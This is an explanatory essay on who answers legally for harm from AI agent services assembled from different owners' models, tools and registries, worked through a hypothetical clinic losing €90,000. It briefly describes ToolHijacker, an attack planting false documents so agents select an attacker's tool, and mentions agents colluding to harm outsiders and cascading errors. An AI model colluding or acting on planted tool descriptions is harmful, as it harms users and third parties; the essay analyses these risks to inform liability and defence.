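# Who answers for harm done by AI services built from many owners' parts

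## How an AI service comes to have many owners, and how it can do harm without a faulty part

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a task, acts through outside tools or services, observes the results and repeats the cycle. Businesses use agents to book travel, draft insurance claims or order supplies. An agent rarely contains everything such a job needs, so its builder may use other people's work, such as a language model published for free download, a payment tool rented from a specialist firm, or a second agent that another company runs on its own computers. A *composed service* is an AI service whose working parts belong to different owners, each of whom controls only their own part. Its models, tools and agents are its *components*, and a *contributor* is a person or firm that supplies one. The *assembler* combines the components and offers the result to users.

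When a composed service does harm, somebody ought to explain what happened, stop the harm, fix the service and compensate for the loss. But every contributor may be able to show that their own component worked exactly as described.

### How the parts come together

A user's request goes first to an *orchestrator*, the agent that splits the task into pieces and chooses which components will do them. For the orchestrator to hand a piece to another company's agent, the two need a common language. Google published one such standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organizations now support it. Every A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file with its name, skills, address and login method. According to the official A2A guide, *Agent discovery*, the orchestrator reads the card to decide whether the agent suits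 the task. It then sends a message, receives a task number and follows the task through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

Under A2A, Ghumare explains, the other agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the orchestrator. That agent may in turn call tools through a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the orchestrator can't see those either. Firms have an obvious commercial reason to keep their workings private, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that knowledge of risks then stays with the supplier and does not reach the user who is supposed to manage them.

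The last step is often a payment. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is an open standard for purchases by agents. Its designers note that existing payment systems expect a person to press the buy button, and they ask whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network is accountable if an agent presses it and the payment is wrong. Their remedy is a set of signed digital records called mandates. A user who is present signs for the exact items and price, while a user who will be absent first signs the conditions under which the agent may buy. A mandate is good evidence of what a person agreed to, but it does not settle who bears the loss when somebody pays without one.

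An assembler can fix the list of components in advance or leave the choice to the orchestrator. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by engineers at Ericsson, describes a range from closed to open arrangements. At the closed end, a provider ships an application with agents and tools it chose itself. In between, an administrator may control the set inside a company network, a travel service may look up the booking agent of one hotel chain it knows, or a consortium of firms may share listings under an agreement. At the open end, an agent searches the whole internet for others that can do the job. An agent it finds may point to more, so the set of possible components can grow while the task is running.

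The difference matters a good deal in law. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan imagines an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z. No human chose that combination, and the firm that deployed X's agent may not know that Z was involved. American product law has a doctrine for the makers of component parts, but Srinivasan argues that it assumes somebody selected the parts beforehand.

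Users find and pay for components through a *platform*, which can be a marketplace, a registry or a blockchain protocol. Some platforms are run by a company, so a buyer with a complaint at least knows which company runs the platform. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its marketplace would offer other firms' agents and tools in one catalogue. According to AWS's *Discovering AI agents and tools*, each listing includes technical specifications, compliance certifications, customer reviews and prices.

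An open registry may offer no such address. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for the Ethereum blockchain with three registries that record agents' identity, reputation and validation, so that agents from organizations with no prior trust can deal with one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without approval, and reports rapid adoption. A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, can also control a blockchain registry. A DAO is a group that runs software and manages money through blockchain programs and makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. It may have no office, directors or registered legal form.

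### A wrong payment with no broken part

A medical clinic, for example, buys its supplies through a composed service. The assembler, A, is a software company that built the orchestrator and sells the service to the clinic. The orchestrator uses a model from B to read suppliers' messages. B is a developer who further trained (fine-tuned) an openly published language model on purchasing documents and put the result online for free. Payments go through a tool owned by C, a payments firm. While running, the orchestrator found C's tool in a registry governed by a DAO, whose token holders are D. A has also registered the orchestrator there.

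One day a supplier writes that a payment of €90,000 for equipment is approved. Nobody at the clinic has approved anything.

1. B's model summarizes the message: the supplier states that the €90,000 payment is approved. The summary is accurate.
2. A's orchestrator forwards the summary and the invoice to C's tool, as its design requires for any message about a payment.
3. C's tool looks up the sender in D's registry and finds a registered agent. Under the tool's published rules, an approval that a registered agent passes on counts as a human's approval.
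4. The tool pays the supplier €90,000.

The registry entry was also correct, because D's rules guarantee only that a registered agent is the one it claims to be. By the time the clinic notices, the supplier is bankrupt and the money is gone.

No component broke its specification. Somewhere between the model and the tool, a sentence in a supplier's message was taken as the clinic's consent, and no component was required to check for that. C had published its rule, but nobody at A had read it, because no person at A chose the tool. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which one agent's output in an open network can become another agent's instruction, evidence or basis for payment.

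### Defects, malice and interaction

Suppose instead that B's model had misread an invoice for €9,000 as one for €90,000. That would be a *defective component*, and the inquiry would lead to B. Defects can also arrive long after the assembler has tested everything. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of an update to a base model that introduces new errors into a product built on it, when the firm that deploys the product does not know this has happened and cannot reverse the change.

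Or suppose that C's tool was a fake whose maker wanted the money. Someone is to blame for a *malicious component* like this, though that person may be anonymous. Zhu and colleagues describe ToolHijacker, an attack that plants false documents in a library of tools so that agents pick the attacker's tool. The natural defence is *provenance*, verifiable information about who made a component and what they made it from.

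The actual clinic case is instead an *interaction harm*, which arises from how components work together although each meets its own specification. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyse such harm under American law. They separate the liability problems that any single agent brings from those that emerge only when several agents coordinate or share a platform. Messages from other agents can widen or narrow the tasks an agent takes on, so that it acts in ways its builder did not anticipate. One agent's error can mislead the agents further down the line, which they call a failure cascade. Agents may also collude in ways that harm outsiders. The person who gave the original instruction deals only with the head agent and has the least control over the agents furthest away. Decisions in such a system, they write, "emerge from collective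 behaviors rather than individual actions", so an expert who studied the design of any one agent would not find the explanation for the harm.

Gabison and Xian's examples are, if anything, easier than the clinic's, because in both of them a drone malfunctions and an investigator has a broken part to look for. In one, a security company's agent detects a break-in at a factory and asks a drone firm's agent to send a drone, which crashes onto somebody's car. In the other, a delivery company's system engages an air carrier and a drone service to take a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City, and the drone drops the cake on a woman. In both, the machines make the arrangements among themselves, and the victim sues everybody in the chain. Gabison and Xian also say that they were reasoning from hypotheticals and from laboratory findings about agents' behaviour, since agents were not yet in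 mass use when they wrote.

Interaction harm can be seen partly as bad design, because a component can meet its specification and still be legally defective if the specification itself is poor. Under the common American test for a design defect, as Gabison and Xian set it out, the injured person must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer, practical and affordable. C could have insisted on a person's digital signature, as AP2 does, which probably makes C the most exposed to liability of the four. But A could have marked the summary as an outsider's claim, B could have trained the model to flag approvals that come from suppliers, and D could have refused to list payment tools that accept second-hand approvals. After the event it is easy to think of a better design for each component, and each owner can answer that another owner's fix would have been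 enough, so showing that the loss was avoidable does not establish who should have avoided it.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists faced this problem before software engineers did. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson still judged officials individually, holding a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

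In the clinic case, everyone meets the first criterion, because the payment needed all four contributions, but most do not meet the second. B had never heard of the clinic. A's staff did not know C's rule, although Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, would ask whether their ignorance was negligent, in which case it would be no excuse. Thompson also rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". C might say this truthfully if rival payment tools work the same way. But if one party may use the excuse, so may all the others, and then nobody is responsible.

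Even so, Thompson concedes that the people who knew of a flaw may have had no power to fix it, while those with the power did not know about it. Thompson also concedes that after an inquiry has given every individual their due share of blame, the harm can still exceed the sum of the shares. In the later essay, Thompson therefore proposes naming independent, well-informed overseers in advance, with a duty to watch over an organization's structure and change it. This is sensible for a ministry or an oil company, where somebody has the authority to appoint overseers, but nobody has that authority over A, B, C and D together unless a contract or a law creates it.

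Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. She found them at several levels: within a company, where no one person makes all the decisions; among the teams and outside suppliers who write separate modules; between software systems that depend on each other; and between software and hardware. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returned to that analysis. Machine learning adds to the problem, because a ready-made model is already the product of many hands before anyone builds it into something else. B's model, for example, is built on an open model that other people made.

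The law or the public might try to blame the group as a whole. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, discusses the British scandal in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients infected blood. Each person's share of the guilt may have been small, but the state and the health service are organized groups that can apologize, pay compensation and reform. But Storrs-Fox does not extend this to every collection of people. A company's left-handed employees are not a group that acts, because they have no goals of their own and do not coordinate apart from the larger company. By that standard, the four owners in the clinic case are not a group that acts either, because they share only a transaction and some of them have never heard of each other.

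*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus, who interviewed engineers and found that people who work on modular systems tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

### Five duties under one word

Much of the argument about "accountability" is confused because the word covers several duties. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum such as a court, a regulator or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum passes judgment and may impose sanctions. Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable party need not have directly caused the harm. It may be the party able to pay compensation, the one able to give an explanation, or the one at the top of the hierarchy. These may well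 be the same party inside a single firm, but they can be different parties in a composed service, so it helps to consider each duty separately.

| Duty | What it means for the clinic | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Show how a supplier's claim became an approval | A has the record of the messages; C knows how the tool applied its rule |
| Stop | Prevent another wrong payment today | A can switch off the orchestrator and C can block payments; D can strike an agent from the registry, but may need a vote; B cannot recall copies that others have downloaded |
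| Repair | Change the service so that the error does not recur | C can demand a person's signature, or A can label outside claims; retraining B's model would help less, since its summary was right |
| Compensate | Give the clinic back its €90,000 | Any owner with money or insurance: probably A or C, possibly D's treasury, hardly B |
| Be sanctioned | Bear a fine, an exclusion or public blame | An owner who did wrong, if there is one |

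Explaining the harm depends on a *trace*, the record of what each component received, produced and passed on during the task. Stopping it depends on *revocation*, the power to withdraw a component, credential or permission so that it can no longer be used. Neither depends much on wealth. If a court ordered B to pay, it would probably recover little money, and the order would not stop the next wrong payment.

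Victims are compensated mostly through liability law, which has two basic standards. Under *negligence*, a person must pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they must pay without proof that they were careless, although the victim must still prove that they caused the harm. Gabison and Xian explain that US courts usually apply strict liability to defective products and negligence to services, and that software has features of both. They add that when a system is very opaque, courts may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which brings negligence close to strict liability in practice.

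When several people are liable, the law also needs a rule for dividing the damages. Under *several liability*, each pays only their own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, who may then claim shares from the others. The choice matters most when somebody is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay a court award or impossible to find or sue. If B owed a share and had no money, the clinic would bear that share under several liability, but the other liable owners would bear it under joint and several liability. Gabison and Xian expect courts to default to joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes. They would prefer the parties to settle the matter by contract beforehand, which is hard to do when the orchestrator has only just found the component.

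### Five views and four questions of fact

There are five main views on who should answer for harm of this kind:

- The firm that offers the service should answer for all of it. The clinic would claim from A, and A could try to recover from the others. Gabison and Xian object that liability for the orchestrator alone gives the makers of the other agents no incentive to improve them.
- Every contributor should be liable for the whole loss, so that the clinic could pursue A, B or C and leave them to settle the shares.
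- Those who govern the platform should answer, which in this case means D's token holders.
- People who only publish models or tools should have protection from liability. B would drop out of the case.
- The money should come from bonds, insurance or a fund, whoever was at fault.

The choice among them depends partly on fairness and partly on four questions of fact. The first is whether the cause of the harm can be established. Investigators call this *failure attribution*, which means finding which component caused the trouble and at which step, and without it nobody can divide a loss by contribution. The second is whether checking the parts shows that the whole is safe. If it does, an assembler who buys only certified components has done enough. The third is who can stop the harm and repair the service, because a duty to do so is useless if it falls on an owner without the means. The fourth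 is whether liability makes contributors careful or drives them away. B, for example, gave the model away for free and could stop publishing tomorrow.

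## The view that the firm offering the service should answer for all of it

The clinic has a contract with A and pays A's invoices, but it has probably never heard of B, C or D. On this view, the clinic only needs to claim against A.

There are reasons beyond convenience to hold A responsible. A chose the components, or chose to let a program choose them, and nobody else could check whether they fitted together. A can demand an *indemnity* from a supplier, a promise to cover A's losses if the supplier's component does harm, and can avoid suppliers who refuse. The clinic can't bargain with firms it doesn't know exist. A can also withdraw the whole service at once. There is also an economic argument. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that act inside users' online accounts and finds that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when part of the harm falls on other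 people.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, hold a version of this view. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their scheme, which borrows from medieval English law on animals and sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone answers for them. The three compare New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, to a Pomeranian with an owner. Nobody at City Hall wrote that answer, but under their scheme the agency or company behind such a system must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.

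California Assemblywoman Maggy Krell made a similar argument for a bill, AB 316. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), she expected the bill to encourage firms to vet AI products before using them and to ensure that some legal entity answers for the harm.

### Blaming the machine

AB 316 had a Canadian precedent. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. The airline refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

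In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and said customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

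Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal ruled without knowing whether another company had built it, which helps the clinic. But Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. The ruling was also about negligence, because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The case concerned a false statement on the company's own website, whereas the clinic lost money because another company's tool acted on a message. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without filing a copy, a mistake that a better-prepared assembler would not make.

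California has since ruled out the airline's excuse by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer defend a civil claim by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section removes only that defence, so a defendant may still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

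The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), called the excuse a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California, and denied that the bill imposed strict liability. Victims must still prove every element of their claim. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where it bore on causation or another party's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later California Legislature analysis of *AB 316*.

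The limits of the banned argument are unclear. The Assembly's privacy committee repeated another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, yet the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. In a Californian court, A could not argue that the orchestrator acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody at A could have foreseen C's rule and that C was more at fault.

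Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not settle which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. Under its wording, all three lose the defence if each developed, modified or used the AI. But the court has no rule for choosing among them, and each may blame the other two.

### Providers, deployers and suppliers in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a *provider* as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, paid or free. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Srinivasan and others use "deployer" differently, for a firm that builds AI into a service for somebody else, which can cause confusion. Under the Act, A is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

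Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An assembler that does any of these things can't escape a provider's duties just by showing that someone else built the original.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Firms that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and technical access they will give. People who publish tools or components under a free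 and open-source licence are exempt, except when they publish general-purpose models. Authorities will be able to fine firms that breach these duties.

A firm that is to answer for the whole service needs roughly this support from its suppliers, but the rules requiring it do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

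Even then they would probably not help the clinic, since ordering medical supplies does not look like a high-risk use. A written agreement also requires the two parties to know of each other before the task begins, and A and C did not. In any case, a fine would not go to the clinic. Victims in Europe must rely on national law and the EU's Product Liability Directive. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that a separate AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

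Singapore chose guidance instead, launching its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agents. Because it is guidance, it does not give a victim a claim against anyone.

### When one company's agent hires another's

Under the much older rule of *vicarious liability*, an employer must compensate for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer gives the orders, takes the profit and can usually pay. In 2023, Mihailis Diamantis proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI along these lines. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues more generally that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs only targeted refinements to deal with them.

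The employment analogy works well for A's own orchestrator. If a human clerk at A had carelessly passed the supplier's claim to the payments desk without checking with the clinic, A would have had to pay for the harm. A program can't commit a legal wrong, so a court would have to ask how a careful clerk would have behaved, which is not especially hard to answer.

The analogy works less well for C's tool, which released the money. C designed the tool and set its rules, so the tool resembles an independent contractor more than an employee of A, and firms do not generally answer for their contractors' mistakes. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine requires a principal who authorized the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents on their own. If C's tool had called a currency-exchange agent run by a fifth company, A would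 have been even further removed from whoever caused the loss.

A's critics can reply that A authorized the hiring, even if nobody there approved this particular hire. An employer may be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and A built the program that chose this one. But A's liability would then rest on its own negligence, and the clinic would have to show that a careful firm would have narrowed the orchestrator's choice.

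### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan wants legislators to extend AB 316 with an explicit rule for agents that combine without direct human authorization. He lists three options in the post but does not choose among them: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. Under the presumption, the clinic would not have to trace fault through the chain, because A would be liable unless it could prove that it should not be.

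Suppose that a court dividing the fault would put 40% on A, 40% on C and 20% on D, and that nobody can collect from D's token holders.

| Rule | Whom the clinic must pursue | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fault | A and C, each for its own share | €72,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Either A or C | €90,000; the one that pays can then claim from the other |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | A | €90,000, unless A rebuts the presumption |

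Srinivasan leaves open what counts as a rebuttal, and much depends on the answer. If A has to show that somebody else's component malfunctioned, it will fail, because none did. If A need only show that it took reasonable care, it may succeed, which would leave the clinic in the same position as before. The stricter test suits interaction harm better, but it comes close to strict liability for A.

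The presumption also falls on the orchestrator's developer, which may not be the firm the victim knows. If A had licensed its orchestrator from another software company, the clinic would have had to find that company first. Srinivasan therefore pairs the allocation rule with rules requiring a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer.

### What A could have foreseen, agreed and fixed

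A did not know C's rule, but it could have foreseen that a supplier's message might contain a false claim and that a payment tool might act on it. Courts tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened, so A's ignorance of the rule would be a weak defence.

How far A could have protected itself by contract depended on how it designed the service. A could have restricted the orchestrator to payment tools whose owners had already signed its terms, though it would have had fewer tools to choose from and might have paid more for them. A would probably still have got no promises from B, who had no reason to make any to people who downloaded a free model.

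A could have fixed this cheaply by labelling outsiders' claims and asking someone at the clinic to confirm any payment above, say, €5,000. Neither change would have needed much help from the other owners. On these facts it seems fair to make A pay, and the clinic would have a reasonable case in ordinary negligence even without a presumption.

### Where the assembler's power runs out

A is less able to find and fix a fault inside somebody else's component. If B's model had misread €9,000 as €90,000, A might not have known why. A could retrain or replace the model because B published it and A has a copy. If B had run the model on its own servers, A could only have stopped using it. Defenders of the view can reply that a firm can owe compensation for a fault it can't repair. A restaurant that serves contaminated lettuce owes its customers compensation even though it can't clean up the farm,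 and it will probably change its supplier.

B earns nothing from A's custom, so A puts little pressure on B by changing supplier. Gabison and Xian's objection about incentives is therefore most convincing here. Others also want the law to reach beyond the firm that deals with the customer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability especially for model developers.

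Contracts can also leave A with a loss that it did little to cause. Software suppliers often cap their liability in their standard terms, for instance at the fees a customer paid over the past year. If A had paid C €600 under such terms, it could recover only €600 from C of the €90,000 it owed the clinic, even if C's rule was the main cause. A large assembler may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a start-up probably can't.

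A could try to cap its liability in its own contract with the clinic. If courts enforced the cap, most of the loss would stay with the victim, even though the rule was meant to make A answer for everything. A legislature that adopted this view would have to decide whether to allow such caps.

An individual may take the blame even if the firm pays for the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's account the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. Medsker and Virmani describe a related injustice, in which firms market systems as autonomous while relying on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. This exposes those workers to liability when something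 goes wrong.

Making the firm liable helps here, because the clinic can claim its money from A without naming a culprit on A's staff. But A could still dismiss the engineer who was on call that day. It could also argue that the clinic's purchasing clerk should have noticed the payment, since AB 316 leaves room for evidence of other people's fault. Air Canada lost with a similar argument, that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on its site. The risk of an individual taking the blame would grow if A responded by having a clerk confirm large payments. Someone who has to approve two hundred invoices a day will eventually miss a bad one, and could then be blamed because their approval is in the log.

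The view works least well when the assembler can't pay damages. Almost anyone can combine a free model, an open registry and a rented payment tool, and offer the result from a website with no staff, no assets and perhaps no name. Such an assembler is judgment-proof, meaning that a claimant could collect nothing from it even after winning in court. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain recognize this limit in their own scheme, which calls low-risk systems without an owner "foxes" and high-risk ones "wolves". Legislators could require assemblers to carry insurance, or let the claim pass to the other owners when the assembler can't pay, but in both cases someone other than the assembler would pay for the harm.

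## The view that every contributor should be liable for the whole loss

The clinic would recover nothing from A if A has no assets, even though C, the payments firm whose tool released the money, is solvent. Supporters of joint and several liability would let the clinic claim the full €90,000 from any owner whose component helped cause the loss.

The clinic knows only that €90,000 left its account, and A and C hold most of the evidence. If the clinic had to prove each owner's share, it would need experts on several systems, and each owner could blame another that the clinic had not sued. If C has to pay first and recover from the others afterwards, it has a good reason to find out what A and B did, and it understands the technology better than the clinic does. A contributor that might have to pay for its partners also has a reason to check who they are.

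French courts apply a similar rule, the obligation *in solidum*, to spare the victim the risk that one of several wrongdoers can't pay. Bruno Deffains explains this purpose in an introduction to Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), an article on dividing a loss among wrongdoers.

### When nobody can separate the causes

A claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Joint liability does not remove the need to prove causation. Lando and Schweizer (2021) point out in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that joint liability only determines how people who have all caused a loss share it.

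The American rule on *indivisible injury* helps the victim more. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on compensation for wrongs, a victim has to show that a defendant's carelessness caused some part of the harm. The defendant must then produce evidence for dividing the harm, or else count as the cause of all of it.

Lando and Schweizer illustrate this with two factories that are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution. One emits 15 and the other 25, and the harm in money is the square of the total, or 1,600. If the first factory had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so its excess caused 375. If nobody can work out the 1,225 but everyone knows that the second factory alone would have caused 625, the first may be liable for the remaining 975. If nobody knows that figure either, it may be liable for all 1,600. Owners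 can therefore limit their liability by keeping good records, which is a useful incentive when they control the evidence.

A different problem arises when only one defendant caused the harm and nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and held both liable for the whole injury because neither could. This rule is called *alternative liability*. Deffains finds it rather strange, because the judge knows that one of the people paying did not cause the harm.

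The clinic does not need this doctrine against A, B and C, because all three contributed to the payment. The clinic would need it if the orchestrator had sent the invoice to two payment tools whose owners were equally careless, only one tool had paid, and the record of which one was lost.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken the drug DES, which doctors later linked to cancer in their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose product her mother had taken. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the doses her mother took. Under this *market-share liability*, a maker pays only its own share, so the victim cannot recover the whole loss from any one maker, as she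 could under joint liability.

Deffains accepts that market-share liability gives victims a form of insurance, but doubts that it leads firms to take the right amount of care. Market-share liability would probably work badly for AI models. The companies made DES to the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair guide to how likely it was to have caused a given injury. Language models differ a good deal, so the developer of a popular model that makes few mistakes could pay mostly for the mistakes of less careful rivals.

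### Component makers and the case against Google

American law limits the liability of component makers, which supporters of joint liability may not like. A judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

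Megan Garcia sued the company that made the Character.AI app, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the app. The founders were two former Google engineers. Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker, and Google replied that the app contained none of its proprietary parts.

The judge ruled in May 2025 that the claim against Google could go ahead. She held that Google had not supplied a component if the app only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without the specialized computing power Google provided. The judge accepted that this much involvement could count as taking part in the integration. She contrasted it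 with an earlier case, in which designing seats together with a car company did not by itself mean that the seat maker had taken part in integrating them into the car.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app company's wrongdoing. That claim required both actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the dangers of its models, and that Google had tailored its services to the app company's needs.

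None of this established that Google was liable, because at that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer called the ruling historic.

The parties in *Garcia* settled before any court decided who was right. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a filing of 7 January 2026 shows that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the settlements as agreed "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen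 the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* is therefore evidence that a technology supplier can face trial as a component maker, but not that it will lose.

The clinic would find it harder to use the rule. B and C did nothing to help A design its service, so the clinic would have to show that B's model or C's tool was itself defective. It would probably fail against B, whose summary was accurate, and have a better chance against C, whose tool accepted second-hand approvals. The exception for integration may also discourage suppliers from helping. An engineer from C who helped A connect the tool safely might have prevented the loss, but would also have given the clinic an argument that C took part in the integration.

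### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes closer to making every contributor answer for the whole loss. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter use there from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

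Software now counts as a product, and a component can be software or a digital service. Liability is strict, but the injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it. This helps with interaction harm, because a component that meets its own specification may still be defective if its maker should have expected trouble when other products connected to it.

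The victim can claim from the product's manufacturer, which includes a firm that puts its own name on somebody else's product. The manufacturer must also pay for harm from a defective component that it integrated or connected, or that it allowed another party to integrate or connect. The victim can claim from the component's maker too, if the component made the product defective. A built an orchestrator that connects to whatever suitable tools it finds, and a court could well treat that as consent to connecting C's tool, even though A did not choose the tool by name. However, the Directive's articles contain no specific rule for connections that software makes while running.

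If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against an importer or an authorized representative or, if there is neither, a firm that stores and ships the product. If no responsible business in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to an online platform where consumers buy from traders, but only if the platform would lead the average consumer to believe that it, or someone under its control, is the seller. D's registry does not seem to be such a platform.

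Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

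If several businesses are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. None can reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a dishonest supplier, also contributed. They also can't limit their liability to the victim by contract, so A's terms of service would not protect it from an injured person's claim.

Two provisions protect suppliers. Under one, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. C would surely argue that A's orchestrator should not have passed on a supplier's claim as an approval, and if the court agreed, C would owe nothing. In cases of interaction harm, this defence could shift much of the loss back to the assembler.

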